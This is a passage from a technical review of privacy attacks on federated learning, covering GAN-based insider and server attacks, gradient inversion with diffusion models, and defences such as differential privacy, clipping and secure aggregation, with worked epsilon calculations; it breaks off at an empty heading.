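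The layer sizes in the paper add up to 105,707 weights for the digit network and 478,665 for the face network. The table shows the total epsilon for one epoch under basic composition if a participant uploads every weight in its network. It also compares the scale of the Laplace noise, before any truncation, with the largest change a participant may upload.

| Budget per weight | Noise scale ÷ largest change | Total epsilon, digits | Total epsilon, faces | Did the attack work? |
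|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 10.6 million | 47.9 million | Yes |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.06 million | 4.79 million | Yes |
| 0.01 | 1,800 | 1,057 | 4,787 | No, and the model did not learn |

Even a budget of 100 for a single weight guarantees practically nothing. *Deep learning and differential privacy notes* (2019) quotes Frank McSherry's reply to both papers. McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, describes a method that satisfies DP with an epsilon of 88.7 but publishes a secret 64-bit number practically every time. The owner draws two random 64-bit numbers, publishes their common value if they match, and otherwise publishes the secret. The draws match about once in 18 quintillion attempts.

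The failing setting also has a weak guarantee. Basic composition overstates its total epsilon because each budget is small. With a delta of 10⁻⁵, tighter theorems reduce the total for one epoch from 1,057 to about 21, and give about 375 for 50 epochs. But an epsilon of 21 still allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than a billion. At budgets of 10 and 100, the tighter theorems barely reduce the total.

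The tests therefore cover two extremes, one where the participants had almost no formal protection and one where the noise was so large that nobody could train a model, yet the guarantee was still poor. They don't include a model that learned well under a meaningful record-level guarantee, which is the case that matters for the claim.

Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that the 2015 protocol has a very large epsilon, and that the methods of Abadi and colleagues could reduce it to a single digit, but they didn't run DP-SGD. They argue that the attack doesn't depend on the method, because the generator will succeed whenever the discriminator is learning. That is a reasonable prediction, but in their abstract they go further and call DP as proposed in both 2015 and 2016 "utterly futile".

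McSherry also disputes that these were tests of record-level DP, because the 2015 protocol sets a budget for each participant. The label "record-level" is understandable, since the protocol's stated aim was to limit leakage about individual training examples, but the noise is scaled to the full range of an uploaded value. If the code truncates the value before adding noise, replacing all of a participant's data can't change that value by more than its range, so the same epsilon covers the whole participant. The successes at 10 and 100 therefore show that an epsilon in the millions doesn't protect anyone, and are no more evidence against record-level DP than against user-level DP.

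### Would DP-SGD stop the attack?

On MNIST, differentially private noise probably wouldn't stop the attack. The attack produced good pictures when the model's accuracy was about 80%, and Abadi and colleagues reached 90% at an epsilon of only 0.5. They had a trusted trainer with all the data, whereas a participant who adds noise alone has fewer images and would lose more accuracy, but might still exceed 80%.

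Clipping would, however, limit the effect of the false label, which works by enlarging the gradients of the victim's real pictures.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2018) came closest to a direct test in *Differentially Private Data Generative Models*. They repeated the attack on MNIST with one victim and one attacker, using the same kind of networks, and it worked again when there was no defence. They then tried two defences in which the victim never trains the shared model directly on private pictures.

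In the first defence, the victim uses DP-SGD to train a variational autoencoder, a network that can generate new pictures like the ones it trained on. The victim then trains the shared model on digits generated by the autoencoder. Everything the victim uploads is post-processing of the autoencoder, so it carries the same record-level guarantee. The epsilon was probably 1, the value Chen and colleagues used in their other attack tests. They report that this defence was not robust against the attack. This supports Hitaj and colleagues' prediction much better than the original noise tests do, although Chen and colleagues state the result in one sentence and don't show the recovered pictures.

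The second defence uses an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from it. The victim trains the autoencoder on private pictures with DP-SGD, runs public pictures through the compressing half, and trains the shared model on the resulting lists. With this defence, the attacker recovered nothing recognisable.

Both defences satisfy DP, but only the second stopped the attack. Chen and colleagues therefore suspect that changing the appearance of the training data helps. This fits how the attack works, because the generator can at best reproduce what the shared model trained on, which here was lists of numbers instead of images of digits. But an attacker who also had the reconstructing half of the autoencoder might be able to turn those lists back into digits, so the method's safety remains uncertain. Chen and colleagues also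 rate DP-SGD as not robust against the attack, but they describe no experiment with it in their account of the attack.

The answer could be different for the faces. The face network has about 4.5 times as many weights as the digit network, and its dataset has only 400 photographs, 150 times fewer than MNIST. By the rule of thumb for DP-SGD, the noise at the same epsilon and number of steps would be about 320 times as large relative to the clipping bound, even if a trusted trainer pooled all the photographs. At a single-digit epsilon the model would hardly learn, so the generator would have nothing to learn from.

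On this dataset, DP-SGD would probably prevent the attack because it would keep the model from training. If there were thousands of photographs of each person, the model could learn a face without relying much on any one photograph. Record-level DP would allow that, so the attack could succeed.

### Is a typical picture a privacy breach?

Hitaj and colleagues state that they have not broken DP. The generator produces a new picture that resembles a real one, while DP only limits what anyone can learn about whether the real one was in the data. They argue that this is the wrong thing to protect, and compare it to encryption that is secure against one kind of attacker but inadequate against an active one. They would ask users whether they want a system in which strangers can recover images that look just like the ones in their picture folder.

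They also accept that the harm depends on the data. If the victim has ordinary medical records, the generator will produce more of the same, and the attacker may learn nothing of interest. If all the records come from cancer patients, the generated records will all describe cancer patients. A generator trained on voice recordings would produce babble, but the babble might reveal the language or the speaker's sex. If the training data were photographs of one woman, the attacker could learn that she has brown hair or wears glasses.

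Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) raise the main objection in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*. They argue that an attacker breaches privacy only by learning more about the training examples than about other members of the same class. A generated 9 is not a breach by this standard. It looks like the training 9s because all handwritten 9s look similar, and any useful classifier has to learn what they have in common. They found no evidence that the generator can distinguish a training picture from another picture of the same class.

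They illustrated this with a model that classifies faces by gender. When they trained a generator to draw the class "female", it produced a generic woman's face. Nobody could tell from it whether a particular woman's photograph had been in the training data.

Vitaly Shmatikov, a member of the team, had co-written the 2015 protocol and so had a stake in the argument. His lecture slides, *Privacy in the Year 2027* (Shmatikov, 2017), define a breach in much the same way, as the gap between what a model reveals about a training example and what it reveals about anyone in the population. But Melis and colleagues write that the protocol needs extremely large epsilons and therefore offers little privacy, so the objection isn't simply a defence of the protocol.

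McSherry similarly argues that if learning about a class counts as an attack on its members, then all of statistics would be "fundamentally broken" too. He adds that a sensible training method should avoid fitting details of a class that only one participant's data supports. On this view, the face experiment shows that the 2015 protocol overfits.

The face experiment is still a concern. Melis and colleagues agree that when all the pictures in a class show the same person, the generated face looks like any photograph of that person, including the training photographs. But they argue that the attack needs one participant to hold all the data for a class, and they know of no real system where this happens.

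If people jointly trained a network to recognise their faces or voices, each of them might well supply the only examples of their own class. The attack would threaten individual privacy much less if a group of hospitals trained a network to recognise pneumonia. Each class would then contain patients from many hospitals, and a generated X-ray would show what pneumonia looks like without showing any particular patient.

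Melis and colleagues also demonstrate a breach by their own standard. Two participants trained a model to classify faces by gender, and one of them trained a separate classifier to detect from the updates whether a certain person appeared in the other's photographs. It scored an AUC of 0.9, where 0.5 would be guessing, even when half the photographs in a batch showed other people. Classifying faces by gender does not require revealing who is in the pictures. The participants added no noise in these tests. On images, the attack got weaker with more than about a dozen participants, because the others' updates mix with the victim's.

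Hitaj and colleagues write that DP for a whole user or device would protect against their attack, although they didn't know how to build a practical system with it. Melis and colleagues also consider this participant-level DP the kind that would, in theory, limit their own attacks.

### Later attacks and defences

Several researchers have since adapted the attack. In *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2018), the attacker is the server. Its discriminator also predicts which participant a picture came from, so the generator can target one participant's data instead of a whole class. The attack no longer needs a class that only one participant holds, and the server doesn't have to interfere with the training. But the server must see each participant's updates separately, so secure aggregation should be a much better defence against this version than against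 the original.

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes a version of this attack by Huang and Xiang in which a malicious participant reconstructed images resembling other participants' medical data. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attacker uses a conditional GAN, which generates images of a requested class, to produce digits missing from its own data, and then gives them false labels.

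Recent surveys differ on whether noise helps. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* lists DP among the defences because noise makes it harder for the generator to learn the sensitive data. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) calls the attack remarkably resilient, at least to record-level DP, as long as epsilon allows the model to keep learning. The 2017 results fit both descriptions. Noise slowed training at the larger privacy budgets and stopped the generator only at the smallest one, where the model also stopped learning.

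Another approach is to change the pictures before training. Zhang and Luo (2020), in *Exploiting Defenses against GAN-Based Feature Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, propose that the victim train a GAN too. Their method, Anti-GAN, works in three steps:

1. The victim's generator learns to produce pictures that keep the features a classifier needs. To measure these features, the victim uses the first layer of a network already trained on ImageNet.
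2. A second objective scrambles the visible detail. It divides each picture into small windows and pushes the variation among the pixels in every window towards a chosen value, which adds noise to smooth areas and blurs the distinction between object and background.
3. The victim blends each real picture with a generated one of the same class and trains the shared model on the blend.

The blending is meant to preserve accuracy, because training on the generated pictures alone lowered the shared model's accuracy on real ones by roughly 20%. Zhang and Luo report that with blending, the model lost little accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the attacker's pictures became much less convincing.

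Anti-GAN has no formal privacy guarantee and is designed to make the attacker's pictures unrecognisable to people. That is a weak standard because, as with pixelated faces, a neural network may still recognise what people can't. The blend also contains part of the real picture. A stronger test would check whether a network can identify people from the attacker's reconstructions.

The original attack might not work in ordinary federated learning. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) tested the GAN attack and eight attacks by the server in a more realistic setting, where each participant takes many training steps before sending an update. The paper concludes that none of the nine could effectively breach participants' data, even without any defence. The best attack required changes to the network that made the shared model considerably worse.

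Their explanation fits the server's attacks better than the GAN attack. Most of the server's methods are meant to reconstruct images from a gradient, which is harder after many local steps. The GAN attack uses only the shared weights, so the number of local steps doesn't directly affect it.

The number of participants is probably a bigger obstacle. The largest experiment in 2017 had 41 participants, while a system for mobile phones may have thousands or millions. When the server averages so many updates, one attacker's false examples barely change the shared model, unless the attacker controls many devices or can exaggerate how much data they hold. The attacker can still train a generator on the downloaded model, but the pictures are less clear without the false label. If thousands of people contribute to the same class, the pictures show what their data has in common instead of what any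 one person looks like.

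## Would protecting whole users instead of single records stop the attack?

User-level DP should stop a participant from reconstructing a class that only one user holds, because it keeps the shared model from learning much about that class. Hitaj and colleagues suggested this defence in 2017, and two working methods appeared later that year. The loss of accuracy depends mainly on the number of users. It can be very small with hundreds of thousands of phones, but ten hospitals could hardly train a model at all. User-level DP protects against a dishonest server only if the noise is added before the server sees the updates.

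### Clipping a user's whole update

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, adapted DP-SGD to federated learning. DP-SGD clips the gradient of one example, while their method clips everything a user's data does to the model in one round:

1. The server selects each of the K users independently with probability q, so a round has qK users on average.
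2. Each selected user's device downloads the weights and trains on its own data, usually for many steps.
3. The device subtracts the old weights from the new ones and clips this update, Δ, to a length of at most S.
4. The server adds up the clipped updates and divides the sum by qK.
5. It adds Gaussian noise to this average and applies the result to the shared weights.
6. A privacy accountant adds the cost of the round to the total, and training has to stop when the budget runs out.

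If all users count equally, the new weights are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{qK}\sum_{k} \bar\Delta_k + \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \sigma = \frac{zS}{qK}$$

where z is the noise multiplier. One user now takes the place of one example in DP-SGD, so the moments accountant works as before. Someone who typed the same password a hundred times gets the same protection as someone who typed it once. Deriving such a guarantee from record-level DP through group privacy would cost far too much, according to McMahan and colleagues.

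Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017) published a very similar method at about the same time in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*. They set the clipping bound to the median length of each round's updates and computed that median without noise, which they acknowledge is, strictly speaking, a violation of privacy.

### Why a class with one owner stays hidden

In the 2017 face experiment, each honest participant had photographs of a single person. Suppose Alice is one of them. Removing her data removes her whole class, and a model trained without it has never seen her face. The attacker's generator could then draw a recognisable portrait of her only by luck. User-level DP limits how much likelier this becomes when she takes part:

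$$P[\text{portrait} \mid \text{with Alice}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\text{portrait} \mid \text{without Alice}] + \delta$$

If an attack would succeed by luck once in a million attempts and delta is negligible, the limit on its success rate is 2.7 in a million at an epsilon of 1 and about 0.3% at an epsilon of 8. At an epsilon of 14 the limit exceeds 100%, so it doesn't rule out any success rate.

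The false label cannot raise this limit, because training the generator is post-processing of the noisy weights, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses each false example after seeing the latest model.

The same inequality also limits how well the model can recognise Alice. All her photographs together can have only a little influence on the model, so under a strict guarantee the face-recognition system in the experiment would hardly recognise any of its 40 users. For some tasks, adapting the finished model to each user can overcome this limit. McMahan and colleagues note that each device can do this with its own user's data, and the adapted copy need not leave the device.

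The guarantee covers the people who contribute data, who may not be the people in the pictures. If a thousand users have photographs of the same celebrity, removing one user's photographs changes the model little, and it may still learn the celebrity's face.

### Ten hospitals or ten thousand phones

With m users per round, the noise on each weight of the average has standard deviation zS/m. For the same noise multiplier, it is therefore 1,000 times smaller with 10,000 users than with 10. The average update can be up to S long in both cases. For a model with a million weights and a noise multiplier of 1:

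| Users per round | Noise on each weight | Length of the noise | Longest possible average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 S | 100 S | S |
| 100 | 0.01 S | 10 S | S |
| 1,000 | 0.001 S | S | S |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 S | 0.1 S | S |

One user's maximum contribution to the average falls from 0.1 S to 0.0001 S, at the same rate as the noise. Adding users therefore makes it easier to learn what they have in common, but no easier to detect any one user's contribution.

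Xu, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2023) tested this relationship on the company's phone keyboard, Gboard, in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. They compared rounds of 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. Both numbers rise 13-fold, so the noise on the average stays the same. The larger rounds gave similar or slightly better final accuracy on more than three language tasks.

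McMahan and colleagues trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit posts by 763,430 users. They report 17.49% accuracy at an epsilon of 4.6 and a delta of 10⁻⁹, compared with 17.62% without privacy. Reaching that accuracy with privacy took rounds of 5,000 users instead of 100, and about 60 times as much computation. With 100 users per round, a noise multiplier of 1 destroyed the accuracy.

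The 17.49% is an estimate, because the full procedure required too much computation for repeated experiments. The training runs used 100 users per round but added only as little noise as 5,000 users would have allowed. The estimate is plausible because, in a separate check, rounds of 100 and 1,250 users gave almost identical accuracy when the same amount of noise was added to the average. With 100 million users, the same procedure would have an epsilon of about 1.2.

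Geyer and colleagues varied the number of users, giving each one 600 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Most users had only two different digits. At an epsilon of 8, accuracy was 78% with 100 users, 92% with 1,000 and 96% with 10,000, compared with 97% for 100 users without noise. The larger groups reused the same 60,000 images, so the improvement came from having more users, not more varied data. The privacy budget allowed 11 rounds of training with 100 users and 412 with 10,000.

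The paper suggests that several hundred hospitals could benefit, because even 78% accuracy was much better than any user could achieve alone. But a user who has seen only two digits cannot learn to recognise all ten. A real hospital treats many kinds of patients, so its own model would be harder to beat.

The result is much worse for ten hospitals. All of them would probably take part in every round, so random selection would not reduce the privacy loss. Keeping epsilon at 8 over 100 rounds, with a delta of 10⁻⁵, requires a noise multiplier of about 7. With a million weights, the noise in each round would be about 700 times as long as the longest possible average update.

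For hospitals, a guarantee for each patient usually makes more sense than one for each hospital, because the noise then depends on the number of patients. It would not hide what is typical of one hospital's patients, but that matters less if every diagnosis occurs at several hospitals.

Health projects may still settle for weak guarantees. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) uses an epsilon of about 13.4 for a federated model, because an epsilon below 1 typically made predictions no better than guessing. An epsilon of 13.4 allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to about 660,000 when the protected data changes, whether that data comes from one patient or a whole hospital.

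### When the server is the attacker

In both 2017 methods, the server receives the updates before it adds the noise. The resulting guarantee limits what other participants and later users of the model can learn, but not what the server can learn.

The server-side GAN attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2018 shows what a server could do with the updates. It works as follows:

1. The server searches for images that would have produced roughly the same update as the victim's data. It does the same for every other participant.
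2. It copies the shared model, adds the victim's update, and extends the copy into a discriminator with three tasks: deciding whether an image is real, which class it belongs to, and whether it came from the victim.
3. It trains the discriminator on the images from the first step, on generated images, and on a separate set of real images, such as the test set.
4. It trains a generator to produce images that look real, belong to a chosen class and appear to come from the victim.

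In a more aggressive version of the attack, the server gives the victim a separate copy of the model that nobody else trains. This produced better images but slightly reduced the shared model's accuracy.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack with ten participants. In one experiment, only the victim's digits were rotated, and the generator produced rotated digits. In another, the victim had photographs of two people wearing glasses, while other participants had photographs of the same people without glasses. The generator produced images of both people with glasses. Its output therefore reflected the victim's own data, beyond the general appearance of the class.

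The datasets were small, and the first step treats each update as a single gradient. This approximation becomes less accurate when devices train for many steps. In a comparison with 20 participants, the original insider attack did not converge because averaging diluted the false examples.

Wang and colleagues, like the inventors of the insider attack, write that their attack does not violate DP. That is fair for record-level DP. But whether a participant's photographs show people with glasses is a fact about that participant, and a user-level guarantee that applied to the server would limit what the server could learn about it. Wang and colleagues did not test such a defence.

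### Hiding the updates from the server

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of secure aggregation for phones, in which the server learns only the sum of the users' updates. Each pair of users agrees on a random number, which one user adds to their update and the other subtracts from theirs.

Suppose Alice's value is 20, Bob's is 35 and their random number is 61, and all sums wrap around at 100. Alice adds the random number to her value and sends 81. Bob subtracts it from his and gets −26, which wraps around to 74. Each number looks random by itself, but together they make 155, which wraps around to the correct total of 55.

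If a phone drops out, its random numbers no longer cancel. Users therefore exchange encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance, so that if enough users remain, they can together remove the leftover numbers. A second layer of random numbers stops the server from exposing a user by falsely claiming that the user dropped out. With 1,024 users and about a million weights, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without this protection.

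Secure aggregation should stop the passive form of the server-side GAN attack, because that form needs the victim's individual update. In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), secure aggregation lowered the precision of a membership inference attack on individual CIFAR-10 models from about 70% to about 50%, the level of guessing. This is expected, because a masked model looks random to the attacker. The test does not measure what an attacker can learn from the sum of the users' updates.

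Secure aggregation gives the server the exact sum of the updates, so a server that knows everyone else's updates can subtract them and recover the victim's. It also leaves the shared model unchanged, so an insider can still train a generator on it. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) likewise notes that secure aggregation alone does not limit what the released result reveals about a donor.

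Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that a server that breaks the protocol could impersonate users when they first exchange keys. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that such a server can get around secure aggregation however many users take part.

Local noise, which each device adds to its own update, also protects against a dishonest server. But with 10,000 users and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise on each weight of the average is 0.01 S, a hundred times as much as with central noise. *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that when noise is added to each training example, a dishonest server can still identify members of the training set if the noise is weak, while strong noise harms the model.

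*The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) presents a system for distributed DP. Each device clips its update, rounds it to whole numbers, adds a small amount of whole-number noise and sends the result through secure aggregation. In the paper's experiments, this was nearly as accurate as adding the noise centrally.

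The table compares the four options for 10,000 users and a noise multiplier of 1:

| Defence | What the server sees | Noise on each weight of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Central noise | Every exact update | 0.0001 S |
| Secure aggregation alone | The exact sum | None |
| Local noise | Every update, with noise of S per weight | 0.01 S |
| Small local noise with secure aggregation | The noisy sum | 0.0001 S |

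The last option limits what both the server and the other participants can learn, but only if secure aggregation works and enough users add their noise. If half of them leave it out, the noise in the sum falls by about 30%, which weakens the guarantee but does not remove it.

### User-level guarantees in use

Google's keyboard is the best-documented use of user-level DP. Xu and colleagues used an algorithm called DP-FTRL, which adds noise to the running total of updates in a way that lets less noise build up. They could not rely on selecting phones at random, because phones train only under conditions such as being plugged in and on an unmetered connection. The guarantee instead depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds pass before it returns.

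The total number of phones therefore matters. With a million phones and 6,500 used per round, the server has to start reusing phones after about 153 rounds. Over 3,000 rounds, each phone might take part about 20 times, which makes a strong guarantee difficult. The populations in the 2023 paper ranged from about 0.8 million to 16.6 million.

In February 2024, Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* gave an epsilon of 8.9 for the first of these models, which predicted Spanish text. The same post gave values from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than 30 models, all at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. An epsilon of 13.69 permits a probability ratio of about 880,000. According to Xu and Zhang's *Synthetic and federated* (2025), every production Gboard language model that Google had trained on user data had a DP guarantee by July 2025. The system added noise centrally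 and relied on a trusted server.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google system that reduces the need to trust the server. Phones upload encrypted training data instead of model updates, and only sealed hardware running approved programs can decrypt the data. Google publishes the programs in a public log, so outsiders can check that the programs add the noise.

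The system also collects the data before training starts, so it can space out each phone's contributions as widely as possible. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, a phone took part at most 3 times, compared with 8 in the old system. Daly and colleagues tested the resulting English model on groups of 3.5 million devices and found that typing speed and the rate of corrections were essentially unchanged.

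They report the privacy loss as zCDP, a single number that can be converted into epsilon and delta. It fell from 0.641 for the previous production model to 0.215, which they describe as a budget three times smaller. At a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, these values convert to epsilons of about 7.8 and 4.3 using Kairouz and colleagues' formula. The permitted probability ratio for one device's data falls from about 2,500 to 76.

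Some other products protect much less than a whole user. The privacy blogger Ted lists a Google service that publishes travel statistics with an epsilon of 2 for one week of a user's data. For someone who contributes every week for a year, the total epsilon is 104 under basic composition.

Google's new system still depends on its hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation has known security weaknesses. The decryption keys expire after a set time, which limits how long the data is at risk. But a successful attack before then could expose what people typed, whereas in the old system the phones sent only model updates.

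## Can generative models recover images from noisy gradients?

A server that receives one participant's exact gradient can often work out which image produced it. This attack is called gradient inversion, and adding noise to the gradient makes it much harder. Generative models can offset part of the noise's effect because they have learned what images look like, and recent attacks using them recover clear faces from lightly noised gradients. Experiments and theory suggest that such attacks fail at the noise levels DP-SGD needs for a single-digit epsilon.

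The insider's GAN attack produces a typical member of a class, while gradient inversion is meant to recover the exact training image. In gradient inversion, the attacker is usually the server, so noise helps only if the participants add it before sending their updates.

### Searching for a matching image

The attacker knows the network and its current weights, and has a gradient g from one participant. A plain search works as follows:

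1. The attacker starts with an image x of random pixels and a label y.
2. They compute the gradient that this image would produce in the network.
3. They measure how far this gradient is from the leaked one.
4. They adjust the pixels to reduce the distance, then go back to the second step, hundreds or thousands of times.

The search is for

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert \nabla_\theta L(x, y) - g \rVert^2$$

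The label is often easy to find because, with cross-entropy loss and a single image, the gradient with respect to the final scores is negative only for the correct class.

Noise disrupts the search because the leaked gradient no longer matches the true image's gradient, so the image that fits it best is distorted. In section one's example, dividing a neuron's weight gradient of (0.1, 0.18, 0) by its bias gradient of 0.2 revealed the input (0.5, 0.9, 0). If noise changes the weight gradient to (0.15, 0.13, 0.05) and the bias gradient to 0.15, the same division returns (1, 0.87, 0.33).

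Geiping and colleagues improved the pixel search in 2020. They compared only the directions of the two gradients and penalised large differences between adjacent pixels, because real images are mostly smooth. This penalty is a simple form of prior knowledge about images, and a generative model supplies much more of that knowledge.

### From pixels to GANs and diffusion models

A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and almost every combination of them looks like static. A GAN's generator G turns a much shorter list of numbers z into a realistic picture. The attacker can therefore search for the list instead of the pixels:

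$$z^* = \arg\min_{z}\; \lVert \nabla_\theta L(G(z), y) - g \rVert^2$$

Limiting the search to images the generator can produce rules out most false matches, including the speckled ones that noise tends to create. But the generator cannot produce every image, and it may be unable to produce the true one. Among GAN attacks, GGL adjusts only the generator's input, z, and often misses fine details. GIAS also adjusts the generator's weights, and GIFD adjusts the values in the generator's intermediate layers.

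A diffusion model builds its image step by step, which gives the attacker a chance to correct the picture along the way. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, use this in an attack that repeats three operations:

1. The diffusion model looks at the current noisy picture and estimates the finished image.
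2. The attacker computes the gradient that this estimate would produce in the attacked network.
3. The model takes its next denoising step, which the attacker bends towards images whose gradient is closer to the leaked one.

In the main experiments, the leaked gradient determines 20% of the direction of each step and the model's usual random step determines the rest. This keeps the picture realistic when the gradient is misleading.

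Meng and colleagues compared their attack with older ones on 256-by-256-pixel photographs of celebrities. They attacked a simple convolutional network, and each gradient came from a single image. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures in decibels how close a reconstruction is to the original. A higher score means a closer match, and a gain of 20 decibels means the typical pixel error is ten times smaller. The last column shows the scores after they added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01 to every entry of the gradient.

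| Attack | What it adjusts | PSNR, no noise | PSNR, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2019 | Pixels | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Geiping and colleagues, 2020 | Pixels, with a smoothness penalty | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| GIAS, 2021 | A GAN's input and weights | 13.4 | 12.1 |
| GGL, 2022 | A GAN's input | 17.5 | 13.9 |
| GIFD, 2023 | A GAN's intermediate layers | 20.1 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuned diffusion model, 2024 | A diffusion model's weights | 29.4 | 11.7 |
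| Meng and colleagues, 2025 | Each step of a diffusion model | 41.1 | 15.0 |

Without noise, the GAN attack GIAS scored lower than Geiping and colleagues' pixel search, so using a GAN does not always help. With noise, all three GAN attacks beat both pixel searches. The new attack still came first, but its lead over the best GAN attack fell from 21 decibels to about 1. The older diffusion attack dropped from second place to below all three GAN attacks, so a more powerful image model does not by itself ensure better recovery.

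### How much noise stops the diffusion attack?

Meng and colleagues repeated their attack at four noise levels. The table converts each PSNR into a typical error per pixel, out of 255 grey levels. The researchers did not clip the gradients or report an epsilon, so the last column gives the epsilon that a single step would have had, at a delta of 10⁻⁵, if the participant had first clipped the gradient to a length of 1.

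| Noise variance | PSNR | Typical error in grey levels | Epsilon with clipping at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 2 | Infinite |
| 10⁻⁴ | 28.0 | 10 | 5,400 |
| 10⁻³ | 24.1 | 16 | 630 |
| 10⁻² | 15.0 | 45 | 92 |
| 10⁻¹ | 9.0 | 90 | 18 |

A score of 9.0 is very poor, since a uniform grey rectangle scores 10.8 against an image whose pixel values are spread evenly from black to white. The attack therefore produced good pictures only when the noise was too weak to guarantee more than almost no privacy, and it had already failed at an epsilon of 18. A clipping bound above 1 would make all these epsilons larger. Clipping would also shrink any gradient longer than the bound, which would make the attack even harder.

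Even these scores overstate how well the attack would work in practice. The reconstruction first gets closer to the true image, then drifts towards a distorted one that matches the noisy gradient. Meng and colleagues report the score at the best step, which they found by comparing each step with the original. A real attacker doesn't have the original and would have to guess when to stop.

Their diffusion model was trained on photographs of faces, and the 41.1 is also for faces, although they describe the attack as needing no prior knowledge of the victim's data. Against the same network without noise, the attack scored 26.0 on pictures of rooms and buildings and 27.4 on ImageNet's mixed photographs. These are still good reconstructions, so the attack works on other kinds of images, but it scores about 14 decibels lower.

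Averaging several images in one gradient weakened the attack about as much as noise did. Without noise, the score for faces fell from 41.1 for one image to 24.5 for two, 17.5 for four and 12.1 for eight.

The attack's success also depended on the network. Without any noise, it scored only 10.8 for faces against ResNet-18, a widely used image network, but above 40 against each of the other five. Meng and colleagues attribute this to how strongly a network's gradient responds to changes in the image, which by their measure is far weaker for ResNet-18 than for the others. The measure is less useful for ranking the other five, because the network with the highest value was not the easiest to attack.

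### When the gradients come from DP-SGD

Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, tested a diffusion model against gradients with both clipping and noise. They gave the attacker an unusually strong position, in which the attacker designs the network. A network with a single layer, whose output is also its loss, has a gradient equal to the input image. Under DP-SGD, the attacker then receives a dimmed picture covered in noise:

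$$\tilde x = \frac{x}{\max(1, \lVert x \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

A diffusion model normally starts from pure noise. Here the attacker starts it partway through, at the step whose noise level matches the picture's, and runs the remaining denoising steps.

A rough calculation shows how much the noise obscures a picture. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels with a typical pixel value of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a length (L2 norm) of about 222. Clipping it to length 1 makes it about 222 times dimmer. The attacker can brighten it again, but this also amplifies the noise. At a noise multiplier of 1, the noise on each value is about 222 times the range from black to white, and even the average brightness of the picture is uncertain by about half that range.

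At a noise multiplier of 0.01, the noise on each value is 2.2 times the range, and the raw picture looks like static. But averaging over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels reduces the noise to 0.08 times the range, so broad shapes become visible. A diffusion model can combine these shapes with what it has learned about faces. A single step at this noise multiplier has an epsilon above 5,000.

Schwethelm and colleagues found that the success of reconstruction depends strongly on how closely the diffusion model's training images resemble the victim's. They also describe an intermediate level of protection, at which a reconstructed face has the wrong details but still shows high-level personal attributes. A low PSNR does not rule out this kind of leak.

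Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, ran a plain pixel search on gradients from a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. The search recovered a recognisable digit when the gradients were unprotected, but returned only noise with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 8.

They also tested PDP-SGD, a variant that Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal had proposed as a more efficient form of private training. The attack recovered practically the same digit as with no protection at all. PDP-SGD adds a penalty to the loss L instead of adding noise to the gradients:

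$$L_{\text{PDP}} = L + \kappa \sum_i \theta_i^2 x_i^2$$

Here each θ is a weight, each x an input value, and κ a constant, which was 0.0001 if the experiment used the stated settings. The formula contains no random noise, so the penalty adds no differential privacy, and an attacker can include it in the search like any other part of the loss. This may explain the result more simply than the gap between a formal guarantee and practical protection that Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues describe. The accuracy results fit this explanation. On a task of recognising hot dogs, DP-SGD at an epsilon of 8 lowered the accuracy of a pretrained network from 88.6% to 84.4%, while PDP-SGD raised it to 89.2%.

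DP-SGD's success in this test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack used no generative model and was unreliable. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues started from weights they knew would lead to a stable reconstruction. In other trials, the search often diverged or got stuck even without noise, and it worked less well on larger or coloured images.

### Do the attacks work in realistic training?

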